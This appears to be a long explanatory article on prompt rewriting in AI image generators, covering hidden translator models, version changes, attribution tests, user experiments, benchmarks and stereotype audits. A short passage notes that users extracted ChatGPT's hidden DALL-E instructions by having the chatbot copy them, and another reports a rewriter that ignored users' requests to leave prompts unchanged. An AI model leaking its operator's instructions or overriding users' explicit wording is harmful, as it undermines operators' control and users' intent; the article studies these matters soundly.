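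Users who tried to stop the model from rewriting their prompts had mixed results. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, a developer asked for an "acrylic painting of a sunflower with bees", and the model rewrote the prompt as a paragraph about pollen-dusted bees under a soft blue sky. Adding "Do not revise my prompt" had no effect. An OpenAI employee then suggested two other instructions. Telling the model that the user needed "to test how the tool works with extremely simple prompts" and that it should use the text "AS-IS" worked, but saying that the prompt already had full detail failed on the same short prompt. Another participant's wording kept the text intact but failed for the next person who tried it.

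The changes could defeat the purpose of a request. One participant asked for OpenAI's logo on a green background. The translator instead described an emblem of openness and artificial intelligence, and the participant got a green coin with a dollar sign on it.

Microsoft once recommended the employee's wording to its customers in *What is prompt transformation?*, but its later page omits the advice. In another forum post, *Dalle-3 is unusable via API*, a developer said the wording had worked "pretty well" but that prompts still sometimes changed.

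Language models can easily copy a sentence, but such requests sometimes fail, probably because the model also receives instructions from the company. These may tell it to add detail or remove certain names, as ChatGPT's did in 2023.

A wording that has always worked so far may still fail. If it succeeds in all of n independent trials, a standard rule of thumb gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with that record:

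**upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) ≈ 3 / n**

Even after 30 successes in a row, the wording could still fail up to about one time in ten, so developers who can see the revised prompt should compare it with the original character by character every time and flag any difference. The revised prompt arrives with the finished picture, so when the check fails, they still pay for a picture they may have to discard. People using a chat window can't make this comparison.

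### Fixing the models and settings

Turning off the translator doesn't help much with reproducibility if the image model itself changes. OpenAI's main protection against this is the snapshot, a dated model name. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare* says developers can use snapshots to "lock in a specific version", and lists one from September 8, 2026, alongside an undated name. OpenAI can later point an undated name at a different version, and the name "chatgpt-image-latest", also in OpenAI's list, strongly suggests that it will. The list has dated names for gpt-image-2 and both GPT-Image-2.5 models, but none for the two GPT-Image-2.6 models, so evaluators who need a fixed version may have to use an older model.

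In the Responses API, the language model needs a fixed version as well as the image model. Developers name the two models in different places, so it is easy to fix the image model's version and forget the language model's.

Fixed versions also expire. Microsoft retired DALL-E 3 on Azure in March 2026, and OpenAI retired it from its own API in May. OpenAI shut down gpt-image-1 in October. Researchers can no longer rerun studies of these models through those services, so they can't recover any pictures or revised prompts they didn't save.

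The same image model can run with different settings depending on how it is accessed. In 2023, OpenAI offered DALL-E 3 in a "vivid" and a "natural" style, and ChatGPT always used vivid. A developer who copied a revised prompt from ChatGPT and ran it with the natural style would have got a plainer picture and might have blamed the prompt's wording.

### When the route changes without notice

A route can change even when the user types the same request into the same product. The smallest such change comes from the "auto" setting for size, quality or background. The Image API's ordinary response reports the values it used and can't list them as "auto", so developers can see what was chosen. When they stream the picture in stages, however, the record may still list "auto". Setting the values explicitly avoids the problem.

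A company can also replace the language model that writes the prompts while keeping the same image model. In one of OpenAI's guides, the sample code pairs GPT-6 Astra with a GPT-Image-2.5 model, while the December 2026 version of OpenAI's main image guide pairs that image model with GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers who update their code to match would change the language model but not the image model. They can see this change in their own code, but their users see only that the pictures look different.

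The choice of translator also limits what a study can show. Urman and colleagues tested gpt-image-1.5 with GPT-5.4 nano, a small language model, and put "Generate an image of this:" before every request. Their results for "GPT-Image" apply to that combination. A larger translator might write quite different prompts, and ChatGPT users may never have used these two models together.

Moving traffic to another image model is the largest change, and Microsoft is the clearest case. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s MAI-Image-2 enters the top three AI image generators in the world* (2026) reported in March that Microsoft was starting to introduce its own model, MAI-Image-2, in Bing and Copilot, which a year earlier had generated images almost entirely with OpenAI's models. In July, Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Image-2.5-Pro and MAI-Voice-2-Flash* (2026) announced that Bing Image Creator was "100% in-house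 by default", with MAI-Image-2.5 as the default model. Eighteen days later, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) introduced the next version, which was "rolling out soon" to other products.

Microsoft has a strong financial reason to do this. It says its own model cut processor costs in PowerPoint by up to 84% compared with GPT-Image-2. Changing the model also changes the pictures. MAI-Image-2.6 scored 91 points higher than its predecessor for rendering text on Arena, a site where the public votes between two models' pictures. Under the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer its pictures to its predecessor's in about 63% of comparisons. A reviewer who tested posters in Bing before and after that upgrade could record a real improvement and wrongly credit it to better-worded instructions.

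Microsoft published these changes, but a user can't tell from a blog post which model drew a particular picture. "By default" allows for exceptions. In OneDrive, the new model is the default for "key" editing scenarios, which suggests that others use something else. For PowerPoint, Microsoft mentions only features that start from an existing image. Microsoft doesn't say in any of the announcements whether a language model rewrites the requests, or which one.

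Evaluators can watch for changes by sending the same set of requests at regular intervals. Davis did this in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025), using 17 descriptions that he had first tried on DALL-E 2 in 2022. He ran them through ChatGPT in November 2024 and again in July 2025, allowing up to three attempts at each. Between those two dates, OpenAI introduced native image generation in ChatGPT, which changed how the chatbot made pictures but not its name. Because Davis's test measures the output of the whole product, it can detect a change but can't show whether the language model or the image model was responsible.

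Response times can provide another clue. Microsoft reports that its switch in OneDrive cut the time within which 95% of requests finish by about 25%, and someone outside the company who had logged response times might have noticed. Changes in traffic can also move that figure, so a sudden shift doesn't prove there is a new model, but it is a reason to rerun the fixed set of requests.

### Testing for a translator that nobody mentions

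When the interface discloses nothing, an evaluator has to work backwards from the pictures. The difficulty is that image models now do much of what translators used to do, so most results have more than one explanation. Bayes' rule shows what matters:

**odds after the test = odds before × P(result | translator) / P(result | no translator)**

Suppose a result occurs 80% of the time in systems with a translator and 20% of the time in systems without one. Seeing that result multiplies the odds that a system has a translator by four. If the image model alone would also produce it 80% of the time, seeing it doesn't change the odds, however striking the picture. The best way to estimate the rate without a translator is to send the same requests directly to the same image model, because without that comparison the rate is a guess.

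The easiest test is to repeat a request. The evaluator sends something short, such as "a chair", 30 times in separate conversations and notes everything in the pictures that the request didn't mention. If many of the chairs stand beside a window in golden light, the translator may be adding those details, or the image model may have learned to draw chairs that way. The test is much stronger if the service accepts a seed. With the seed and all other settings fixed, large changes in content point to a random step before the image model. The company could also have changed the model between requests, so the evaluator should send them close together. Identical pictures don't rule out a translator, since it could always give the same answer or reuse a stored one.

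One way to test whether something has tidied up the request is to send garbled text. A translator may correct it, as GPT-4 did in the DrawBench test, so a sensible picture suggests that the text was rewritten. Another test is to include a task that an image model with a simple text encoder would be unlikely to manage, such as "Take the list fox, heron, newt. Replace the last animal with a teapot and draw the result." A system that draws a fox, a heron and a teapot has processed the instruction in some way, but not necessarily with a separate translator. A native model might also manage the task, as might an image model that plans before it renders.

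Sometimes the language model's words end up in the picture. An evaluator can end a request with "holding a sign that reads" and leave out the text. If the system adds phrases to the end of prompts, the image model may paint them on the sign. Words such as "high detail, no text" would be hard to explain any other way. A sign that reads "Hello" isn't evidence of added text, because an image model can make that up by itself.

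Exact counts are a poor test for a translator, although they are useful for judging a product. As the Tencent and TikTok studies found, rewriting can make counting better or worse, so a good or bad score could mean either thing. Even with a direct route for comparison, the evaluator needs a lot of pictures:

**standard error of the difference = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct counts on the two routes, and n is the number of pictures from each. If the shares are 60% and 75%, 50 pictures per route give a standard error of about 9 points, so the 15-point difference could easily be chance. With 200 per route, the standard error falls to under 5 points, and the same difference is convincing evidence that the routes differ. The cause could still be a setting or a different version of the image model.

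A request in a language other than English can give a more specific clue. Suppose a German request asks for a bottle labeled "Gift", which means "poison" in German. If the label reads "Poison", something has translated a word that it should have copied. If the bottle has a ribbon and a bow, the system has probably read the word as English. A correct label doesn't show whether a language model rewrote the request, because a model can rewrite a prompt without translating it. In the audit by Urman and colleagues, DALL-E 3 and Imagen returned every revised prompt in English, but the GPT-Image setup returned 52.6% of its revised prompts in other languages. That share ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the language, the country and the topic. The test is therefore better at detecting a model that translates everything than at ruling out a model that rewrites prompts.

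OpenAI's direct route allows a check that doesn't involve looking at pictures. The Image API reports how many text tokens the input prompt contained. If the user's words go through unchanged, the count should follow a simple pattern:

**reported text tokens = tokens in the user's prompt + a constant**

The constant allows for any fixed text that the system adds. An evaluator can send prompts of very different lengths and see whether the token counts fall on a line. If a five-word prompt sometimes counts as 20 tokens and sometimes as 150, something is expanding it. A perfect line is weaker evidence that the prompt was left alone, because OpenAI could count the tokens before rewriting it. The API can also report text tokens in the output. These would show that the system wrote something before or alongside the picture, though it might have been a layout plan rather than a new prompt.

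### What a chatbot can tell you about itself

Many people ask the chatbot whether it rewrote their prompt or which model drew the picture, but its answer is weak evidence. A language model learns mainly from training data collected before its release in a product, and it can't observe the software around it. Unless the company has described the current setup in the model's instructions, the model produces a plausible answer from what people wrote about earlier systems. Even an accurate description can go out of date if the company starts sending requests to another image model. The company may also have told the chatbot not to discuss the matter.

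A chatbot's answers about text in the current conversation are more reliable. If the chatbot wrote a tool call, the revised prompt may still be in its input, and it can copy the words out. Users obtained ChatGPT's instructions for DALL-E 3 this way. But the chatbot may paraphrase, or may have lost access to the call by the time the user asks. Developers can measure how often it repeats the prompt exactly by using an API that returns the revised prompt. They ask the language model to repeat what it sent in each of 50 conversations, then count the answers that match the returned prompt exactly. The result applies only to that model and setup.

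### Pictures as evidence of a model's attitudes

The same uncertainty affects claims about what a chatbot "really thinks" that are based on the pictures it makes. If someone asks a chatbot for a comic about its feelings on being switched off, and the comic shows a frightened robot, the frightened look may come from the language model's instructions or from the image model. It helps to know which before interpreting it.

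When a two-model system draws a frightened robot, the revised prompt usually shows which model the fear came from, and nobody can tell without it. If the language model wrote "a frightened robot begs not to be switched off", the fear came from the language model, and the drawing adds nothing to that sentence, which is easier to study. If it wrote only "a robot being switched off", the image model supplied the expression. The image model is separate from the chatbot and probably learned from a great many drawings in which robots in that position look frightened.

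Native image generation, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o, removes part of this problem. A picture made this way is evidence about GPT-4o, or at least about a system in which GPT-4o plays a large part. But it shows how the system draws when someone asks for a comic about a chatbot's feelings. That request invites a story, and frightened robots are common in such stories.

As a control, the researcher can ask for the same comic about another company's chatbot, an old lighthouse lamp and a fictional robot butler, repeating each request enough times to compare rates. If all of them look equally frightened, the fear is a convention of the genre. If fear appears mainly when the chatbot draws itself, that difference needs explaining, although the cause could still be the large number of existing stories about that chatbot. The researcher should also ask for the story in words alone. A difference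 between the words and the pictures would be interesting in a native system, but in a two-model system it might only mean that different models produced them.

### A minimum log

To make a result reproducible, an evaluator should save the following for every attempt:

- The request exactly as sent, with the earlier conversation, uploaded files, and anything that the evaluator's own software added. In a chat product, this includes custom instructions and saved memories, or a note that both were off.
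- The date and time, the product or API, and the request ID if there is one.
- The full names of the language model and the image model, with dated versions where they exist. If the product doesn't reveal a model's name, the entry should be "unknown" and not a guess based on the company's announcements.
- The developer's instructions to the translator.
- The revised prompt for each picture, copied exactly. An empty field, a missing field and a prompt identical to the request are different results and need different entries.
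- The settings sent and the settings that the system reports having used, including the complexity level on GPT-Image-2.6 and the seed, steps and guidance strength on services that offer them.
- Every picture, including the bad ones, and every refusal. When OpenAI blocks a request, OpenAI's error message may state whether the block came from the input or the output.
- The token counts and the response time, which cost nothing to keep and may later reveal a change that nobody announced.

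With a chat product, several of these entries will be "unknown", and no one can repeat the test exactly. The evaluator can still publish the request, the dates and the full set of pictures, so others can send the same request to the current version and compare the rates.

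## Measuring what each model contributes to the result

A test score for an image product reflects the work of the user, the translator and the image model together, so two products can reach the same score in different ways. In tests by Abdulrahman and colleagues on prompts that need inference, FLUX.2 klein scored 61.8% with a translator and Qwen-Image-2.1 scored 61.6%. Without a translator, they scored 47.4% and 42.0%. Someone who saw only the scores with a translator would think the two image models were equally good.

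If a company is unhappy with its pictures, the combined score won't show whether it should replace the image model, rewrite the translator's instructions or give users more control, which cost very different amounts.

### A two-by-two test

The basic test runs two versions of each request on two image models:

1. Collect a set of requests. For each one, write a checklist of what the picture must show before anyone rewrites the request.
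2. Run the translator once or more on each request and save every revised prompt.
3. Send the original and revised prompts to both image models with the same settings. For each image model, use the same seeds for both versions.
4. Have a judge compare every picture with the checklist, without knowing which prompt or model produced it. Record refusals separately, since a safety check may block one version of a prompt and allow the other.

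The checklist matters most when a request implies something that it doesn't mention. *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) pairs 1,080 prompts with about 13,500 yes-or-no questions. If a prompt describes someone squeezing a ripe tomato, the picture should show juice bursting out. A judge that sees only the prompt has to infer this, and its mistakes add to the image model's.

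Reusing seeds removes some of the random variation, but only within one image model. Two image models may turn the same seed into different noise, so comparisons between them need more pictures.

The results fill a table with four cells. This one uses Abdulrahman and colleagues' scores on prompts that need inference.

| Image model | Plain prompt | Rewritten prompt | Gain from rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
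| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 37.7 | 50.8 | 13.1 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 42.0 | 61.6 | 19.6 |
| Gain from the newer image model | 4.3 | 10.8 | |

Suppose a company moves from Stable Diffusion with plain prompts to Qwen-Image with a translator, and its score rises by 23.9 points. If it had changed the image model first, it would credit that model with 4.3 points and the translator with 19.6. If it had added the translator first, it would credit the translator with 13.1 and the image model with 10.8. Both calculations are right. They differ because the two changes help each other:

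**interaction = gain from rewriting on the new model − gain from rewriting on the old model**

Here the interaction is 19.6 − 13.1, or 6.5 points, and it can't be credited to either model alone. A report should therefore give all four scores instead of a single split of credit between the models. The same grid can measure unwanted traits such as stereotypes if the judge counts those instead of requirements met.

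Results also depend on which translator the tester picks, so "with a translator" is too vague a description of a test condition. On Stable Diffusion, a translator with 2 billion parameters raised the inference score by 1.8 points, while the one with 32 billion raised it by 13.1.

Using one translator for every image model can produce a misleading ranking. *SCOPE* (2026) ran the translator from Z-Image, an open image model, in front of three other models, which scored 0.76 (Qwen-Image), 0.44 (FLUX.1 dev) and 0.42 (Stable Diffusion 3) on GenEval. On requests for a single object, the easiest part of the benchmark, FLUX.1 dev scored only 0.53. It scored much higher than that on the whole benchmark without a translator in tests by Chen, Pan and colleagues at TikTok. The rewritten prompts therefore probably suited it badly, although the test setups may also differ. *Boogu-Image-0.1* warns of this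 mismatch. It's best to test each image model with plain prompts, with a shared translator and with its own translator.

### Adding the user to the experiment

These tests treat the request as fixed, but real users look at the picture and change their words. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured how much those changes contribute to the result. They preregistered two experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. The final samples contained 3,750 people and nearly 37,000 prompts.

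Participants had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts, and they saw the picture after each one. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best picture ranked in the top fifth. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three systems:

- DALL-E 2, which received the person's prompt directly.
- DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction telling GPT-4 to leave the prompt unchanged. The paper calls this the verbatim condition.
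- DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting prompts as it did by default.

Participants didn't know which system they were using or that a language model might change their words. They did know that none of the systems remembered earlier prompts.

In December 2023, 1,893 people each tried to copy one of 15 pictures by writing prompts. The pictures included business images, graphic designs and photographs of buildings. The researchers measured success with CLIP, a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers so that similar pictures get similar lists. They made ten pictures from each prompt and averaged their similarity to the target. A second measure, which tracks human judgments of similarity more closely, gave consistent results.

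In the summer of 2025, another 1,857 people designed a logo from one of 15 short briefs. One brief came from a family-owned brewery in Vermont and required a pine tree, hops and barley. There was no target to copy, so GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model that accepts images, compared nearly 21 million pairs of logos. The researchers converted its choices into a strength for each logo, using the Bradley–Terry model:

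**P(logo A beats logo B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B))**

### The replay test

People who used DALL-E 3 had a better image model, but they also wrote different prompts. Their prompts were about 24% longer than those of DALL-E 2 users. To separate the two effects, Jahani and colleagues took the prompts that people had written for one image model and ran them on the other. Let Q(model, prompts) be the average quality of the pictures:

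**model effect = Q(DALL-E 3, prompts written for DALL-E 2) − Q(DALL-E 2, prompts written for DALL-E 2)**

**prompting effect = Q(DALL-E 3, prompts written for DALL-E 3) − Q(DALL-E 3, prompts written for DALL-E 2)**

Adding the two lines cancels the replayed term and leaves the whole difference between the groups. The published parts don't sum exactly to that difference because the researchers estimated each one with a separate statistical model.

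The researchers replayed the copying experiment several weeks after the original sessions. OpenAI could have changed its models in the meantime, so the researchers also generated new pictures from the original combinations of prompt and model. Anyone who replays old logs should do the same, because an unannounced update would otherwise look like an effect of the prompt.

| Compared with people using DALL-E 2 | Copying: gain in similarity | Logos: gain in strength |
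|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, verbatim | 0.0164 | 0.8075 |
| Part due to the model | 0.0084 | 0.748 |
| Part due to changed prompts | 0.0079 | 0.0577 |
| DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting | 0.0069 | 0.8337 |

### When the user is copying a picture

In the copying task, the better model and the changed prompts each account for about half of the gain. The total gain is modest, at 0.19 standard deviations, and the evidence for the prompting effect (p = 0.024) is weaker than for the model effect. The upgrade added roughly 0.022 at the low end of the results and 0.010 at the top.

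Replaying DALL-E 3 users' longer prompts on DALL-E 2 raised similarity by only 0.0020, which could easily be chance. People had apparently learned to supply details that only DALL-E 3 could use. Companies that test a new image model on prompts from their logs can therefore underestimate the improvement. In this experiment, that test would have shown only about half of the improvement that users eventually got.

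With GPT-4 rewriting the prompts, the advantage over DALL-E 2 was much smaller:

**share of the gain lost = (0.0164 − 0.0069) / 0.0164 = 0.0095 / 0.0164 ≈ 58%**

The 95% confidence interval runs from 40% to 76%, so the loss is large even at the low end. The remaining gain of 0.0069 is slightly below the 0.0084 from replaying prompts people had written for DALL-E 2. When GPT-4 rewrote their prompts, people who could see DALL-E 3's pictures and respond to them did no better than people who had never used DALL-E 3. The difference between the two gains could be chance, but rewriting seems to have canceled most of the benefit of learning to use the new model.

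Rewriting may have harmed the results more than the experiment measured, because the hidden instruction often failed. GPT-4 still changed 59% of the prompts in the verbatim condition, though usually less heavily, so the experiment compares heavy rewriting with lighter rewriting.

It also doesn't show what caused the loss. GPT-4 may have made good prompts worse, or people may have written worse prompts because their changes no longer affected the images predictably. The researchers could have distinguished these explanations by replaying the rewriting group's original prompts verbatim, but they replayed only the other two groups' prompts.

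### When the user is designing a logo

For the logos, about 93% of the gain came from the better image model. The prompting effect was small and could be due to chance. A strength difference of 0.8075 means a typical DALL-E 3 logo would beat a typical DALL-E 2 logo about 69% of the time. With rewriting, the figure is about 70%.

The gain was 3.2% larger with rewriting, but the confidence interval ran from −5.6% to 12.1%, so this is not evidence that rewriting helps with logos. It does suggest that rewriting did little harm there, whereas it did a lot of harm in the copying task.

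The most likely reason is that the tasks have different kinds of goals. Someone copying a picture knows what it should look like, but GPT-4 received only their words. If the target has a bare wall and the translator adds a sunlit window, the picture moves away from the target, and the user has to undo the change without being able to see the text that caused it. A logo brief fixes only two or three elements, so a translator can add a border or a color scheme without breaking any requirement. DALL-E 3 also drew better in general, which helped with almost any sensible prompt.

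The experiments were also eighteen months apart, and OpenAI might have changed the rewriting step in that time. They used different measures, so it makes sense to compare percentages within each task but not 0.0164 with 0.8075.

The logo scores depend heavily on how GPT-4.1 nano judges designs. Jahani and colleagues asked people to judge about 19,000 pairs and found that the judgments often disagreed. Agreement on individual briefs was frequently below 0.6 and sometimes near zero or negative, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. DALL-E 3's large advantage is probably real despite this problem, but a small effect of rewriting might not be, especially if GPT-4.1 nano favors elaborate designs.

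### What carries over to current systems

DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 are obsolete, so 58% is not a reliable estimate of how much of an upgrade's benefit a translator removes in late 2026. Translators have improved, users can now upload the picture they want to copy, and many systems retain earlier turns.

The language model still can't preserve a goal that it hasn't been given. Most benchmarks take their requirements from the request, so they can't show what happens when an art director has a particular composition in mind and describes only part of it.

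A current version of the experiment would have people work towards a fixed target through two routes to the same image model, one where a language model rewrites their prompts and one where it doesn't. OpenAI's Responses API provides the first route and its Image API the second. Replaying each person's original prompts on the other route would show how much of any difference comes from the rewriting and how much from what people learned to type.

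### Scoring the prompt writer

Most image benchmarks fix the prompts and compare image models. *AtelierEval* (2026) fixes the goals and compares the people and language models that write the prompts:

**prompt writer's score = average, over tasks and image models, of how well the picture meets the original goal**

Averaging over several image models keeps a writer from scoring well through tricks that work on only one of them.

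The benchmark has 360 tasks in three equal groups. Open-ended tasks give a vague description of a scene or mood. Constrained tasks list exact requirements, such as the number of objects or the wording on a sign. In imitation tasks, the writer is given a picture and has to write a prompt that would reproduce it. Each writer gets one attempt per task and doesn't see the result.

The study tested eight language models, each with a simple instruction and a more structured one, along with 24 novices and 24 skilled users. Four image models generated the pictures. The scoring system combines GPT-5.4 with examples that human experts had already rated. Its quality ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.81, close to the 0.83 among the experts themselves, and it was right on 93.4% of the yes-or-no checks on images.

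With the simple instruction, GPT-5.2's prompts met 73.2% of requirements on Gemini 3 Pro Image but only 53.6% on SDXL, an older open model. Changing who wrote the prompts could make a bigger difference. On Gemini 3 Pro Image, novices' prompts met 58.2% of requirements and skilled users' prompts met 84.9%. Skilled users' prompts met 65.4% on SDXL, slightly more than the 64.1% GPT-5.2's prompts met on the much newer FLUX.1 Pro.

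The language models rank in broadly the same order on the stronger image models. The paper reports that this holds for every image model, but on SDXL the order changes, and seven of the eight language models score between 51.8% and 54.8%. A weak image model can hide differences between language models, so developers choosing a language model should test it with the image model they plan to use.

The table shows the percentage of requirements met in the constrained tasks. The language models used the simple instruction. The last column shows how many of the requirements the prompt stated.

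| Who wrote the prompt | GPT-Image-1 | FLUX.1 Pro | Stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: task text sent directly | 69.6 | 32.2 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.2 | 38.6 | 37.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.5 | 39.4 | 36.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6 | 34.4 | 27.8 |
| Novices | 62.8 | 50.1 | 48.2 |
| Skilled users | 81.5 | 72.4 | 78.1 |

Adding an outside language model lowered GPT-Image-1's score from 69.6% to about 47% but raised FLUX.1 Pro's from 32.2% to about 37%. *AtelierEval* describes GPT-Image-1 as having its own internal rewriter and attributes the drop to a conflict between the two language models.

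The last column suggests a simpler explanation, because the language models' prompts stated only about a third of the requirements. GPT-Image-1 could use the full task text, so its score fell a lot when a shorter version replaced it. FLUX.1 Pro worked poorly with the full text, so even an incomplete rewrite helped. The two explanations could both be partly right. A good test would be to send GPT-Image-1 a rewrite that keeps every requirement. If its score recovers, the missing requirements were the problem.

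The imitation tasks help explain the result of Jahani and colleagues' copying experiment. With GPT-Image-1 and the more structured instruction, the three strongest language models met between 74.3% and 77.5% of requirements, while skilled users met 70.4%. Language models can therefore describe a picture well when they see it, but in the copying experiment GPT-4 had to improve the user's description without seeing the target picture.

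*AtelierEval* keeps the best of four pictures for each prompt, which overstates how reliable every writer would be in a product that returns only one. If a prompt succeeds 40% of the time, at least one of four pictures will succeed about 87% of the time (1 − 0.6⁴). Keeping the best picture is reasonable for a designer who will choose from several. The single-attempt rule understates how well people do, because they can usually see a picture and correct it.

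### Answers written inside images

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a way to test an image model's knowledge as well as its drawing ability. OpenAI took existing tests of language models' biological and cybersecurity capabilities and prompted the image model to produce a picture containing visible reasoning and a final answer. The evaluators graded only the answer, using the original tests' criteria. Neither GPT-Image-2.5 model crossed OpenAI's "High" threshold in either field.

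The method is useful because it tests what a user could get out of the system as a picture. A model that can't chat might still draw a correct diagram of a dangerous procedure, which an ordinary text test would miss. The method also lets OpenAI compare the results with those of its language models.

However, the final answer doesn't show which part of the system solved the problem. If a language model rewrites the request first, it can solve the problem and put the answer in the image model's instructions. The system card doesn't specify whether a language model rewrote the test questions.

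In *Pixel is All You Need*, Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave image systems a card with a printed question and an empty answer box, and told them to complete the task. GPT-Image-2.5 answered 98.0% correctly, but the researchers couldn't turn off its language model. They could turn off the rewriter in Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro, and when they did so with the same question, instruction and seed, the system's score fell from 91.7% to 0%. The published scores for individual tasks are all multiples of ten, so the sample was probably small, but chance can't explain a difference that large.

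Without the rewriter, the image model left every box empty, even when the task was only to copy text from the card. It may not have interpreted the prompt as a request to write anything, so its score of 0% doesn't show that it lacked the knowledge to answer. A better control, run on several open models, kept the rewritten prompt, including its guidance about where and how to write, and deleted only the answer. The four open image-editing models then scored 0% on factual and arithmetic questions.

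Knowledge can also be present in one part of an image model and have no effect on the picture. Qwen-Image-2.1 uses a language model as its text encoder. When Chu and colleagues decoded the numbers this encoder passes on, the start of the correct answer was among the ten most likely tokens for 140 of 150 factual questions. The image model wrote none of those answers. Grading only the pictures would miss this knowledge, which another developer might be able to make usable with more training.

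Reasoning before drawing has the same effect as using a rewriter. SenseNova, a single model that handles both text and images, can write out its reasoning before it makes a picture. The picture was correct in 287 of the 290 cases where the reasoning contained the correct answer, and in 1 of the 10 cases where it didn't.

These results reflect current methods of training image models and may not hold for later models. Chu and colleagues also trained small models from scratch with only pictures as input and output. One with 130 million parameters solved 98.1% of new problems combining arithmetic with painting when it could write its steps over several frames, but only 29.2% when it had to answer in a single frame. Writing out its steps can therefore help a model find the answer, at least when it has learned to use them.

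OpenAI's evaluators would learn more by grading the reasoning as well as the answer. *Thinking with Video* (Tong, Mou and colleagues, 2025) graded both for Sora 2, OpenAI's video model. Sora 2 gave the right spoken answer to 92% of problems in a standard mathematics test. The team then examined 115 problems, drawn from several tests, on which both the spoken and written answers were correct. Only 13.9% had a fully correct written solution, and in 43.5% the working was unreadable or wrong. Correct answers beside nonsensical working suggest that something other than the video model solved the problem. The researchers couldn't turn off any rewriter Sora 2 may have, but turning off the rewriter in another video model, Wan 2.5, reduced its score on grade-school mathematics from 78.4% to zero.

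A low score can be misleading too, because a model may know the answer and misspell it. A simple control is to put the correct answer in the prompt and ask the model to write it. If spelling errors are equally likely whether or not the model had to find the answer:

**share of answers known ≈ share answered correctly / share written correctly when supplied**

A model that answers 40% of questions correctly but can write only 80% of supplied answers probably knows about 50%.

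When testing whether a product could reveal dangerous information, evaluators should leave the translator on, since users will have it. When testing whether the image model is dangerous by itself, for example before its weights are released, they should remove the translator and any reasoning step that can be switched off. A low score on one test doesn't rule out a high score on the other.

### What a benchmark report should include

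- **The translator.** Give its name and version, its instructions, and the route through which the requests passed. If the product doesn't disclose these, the score belongs to the product and not to the image model.
- **Scores with and without it.** Use the same requests, settings and judge, and take the requirements from the original request. If nobody can turn the translator off, say so next to the score.
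- **At least one task with a goal that the prompt doesn't fully describe**, such as copying a picture. Otherwise the benchmark will reward useful additions and miss the loss of control.
- **The number of pictures per prompt**, and whether the score is their average or the best of them.
- **Variation across repeated rewrites.** A translator can write a good prompt once and a poor one the next time.

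Many pictures from a single rewrite can't reveal that last kind of variation. Suppose an evaluator makes R rewrites of one request and K pictures from each. Let r be the standard deviation between rewrites and s the standard deviation between pictures from the same rewrite:

**standard error of the average score = √(r² / R + s² / (R × K))**

If r is 10 points and s is 20, one rewrite with 20 pictures gives a standard error of about 11 points. Spreading the same 20 pictures over ten rewrites, two for each, reduces it to about 5.5. In a benchmark with thousands of requests, one rewrite per request is enough for a reliable average, because the errors largely cancel out. But a single rewrite doesn't show how much the results will vary for a user who sends the same request twice, so the evaluator should repeat the rewriting for at least a sample of requests and publish the spread.

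## Tracing a stereotype or other unwanted trait to its source

In spring 2024, asking DALL-E 3 for "a successful person" typically produced a picture of a young white man in a suit, standing in a high-rise office. For *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) generated 20 of these pictures and read the revised prompt behind each one. The typical prompt they published specifies a modern office, a tailored suit, a luxury watch and a view of the skyline. None of the 20 prompts mentions ethnicity, gender or age, yet every picture shows someone who appears to be white, male and young. They concluded that the office came from the revised prompt, while the image model added the person's apparent ethnicity, gender and age.

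Reading the revised prompt is the right way to start, but the language model may still introduce a stereotype without naming it. For example, "tailored suit" and "briefcase" may lead an image model to draw a man more often than "a successful person" would. To find out, a tester has to send the original request directly to the same image model and compare the pictures with those from the revised prompt. Urman and colleagues both read and replayed prompts on a much larger scale, and testers can adapt their procedure to other traits.

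### Building the set of requests

The audit starts with 280 short descriptions of everyday situations, such as "a living room" or "a family". They cover 14 topics, including housing, work, religion and policing, with 20 descriptions for each. Researchers from 12 national backgrounds wrote them together to avoid assuming a Western setting.

Each description appears once in English without a place, as a baseline, and then with a place in a language people use there. "A living room in Italy", for example, goes to the system in Italian. Google Translate produced the first versions, and native speakers corrected them. Some places have more than one language: Switzerland appears in German, French and Italian, and India in English and Hindi. That makes 31 pairings of language and place, across 15 languages:

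280 + (280 × 31) = 8,960 requests

The team sent these to DALL-E 3 in January 2025, to Google's Imagen 4 in March 2026, and to GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026, with GPT-5.4 nano as the translator. They analyzed one revised prompt per request and translated any in other languages into English.

When asked for an opposition politician in Australia, DALL-E 3's translator put the Sydney Opera House in the background and a koala in the foreground. When asked for a person doing sports in Egypt, it made the person a runner beside the Nile, with pyramids in the background. Urman and colleagues defined two measures to find out whether the translator regularly makes such additions.

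### How much a place changes the prompt

Markedness measures how far the revised prompt moves when the request names a place. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The measure compares the directions:

**markedness = 1 − cos(revised prompt without a place, revised prompt with the place)**

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the embedding of the prompt without a place is (1, 0) and that of the prompt with a place is (0.8, 0.6), their cosine similarity is 0.8, and the markedness is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If the second embedding were (0.6, 0.8) instead, the similarity would be 0.6 and the markedness 0.4.

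The United States had the lowest average in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom at 0.24 to 0.35. Finland in Finnish had the highest, reaching 0.47 with DALL-E 3, followed closely by Middle Eastern and North African places. Urman and colleagues conclude that the US is the closest thing the translators have to a default.

High markedness isn't a fault, since a living room in Cairo should differ from one in Chicago. The comparison also has two complications:

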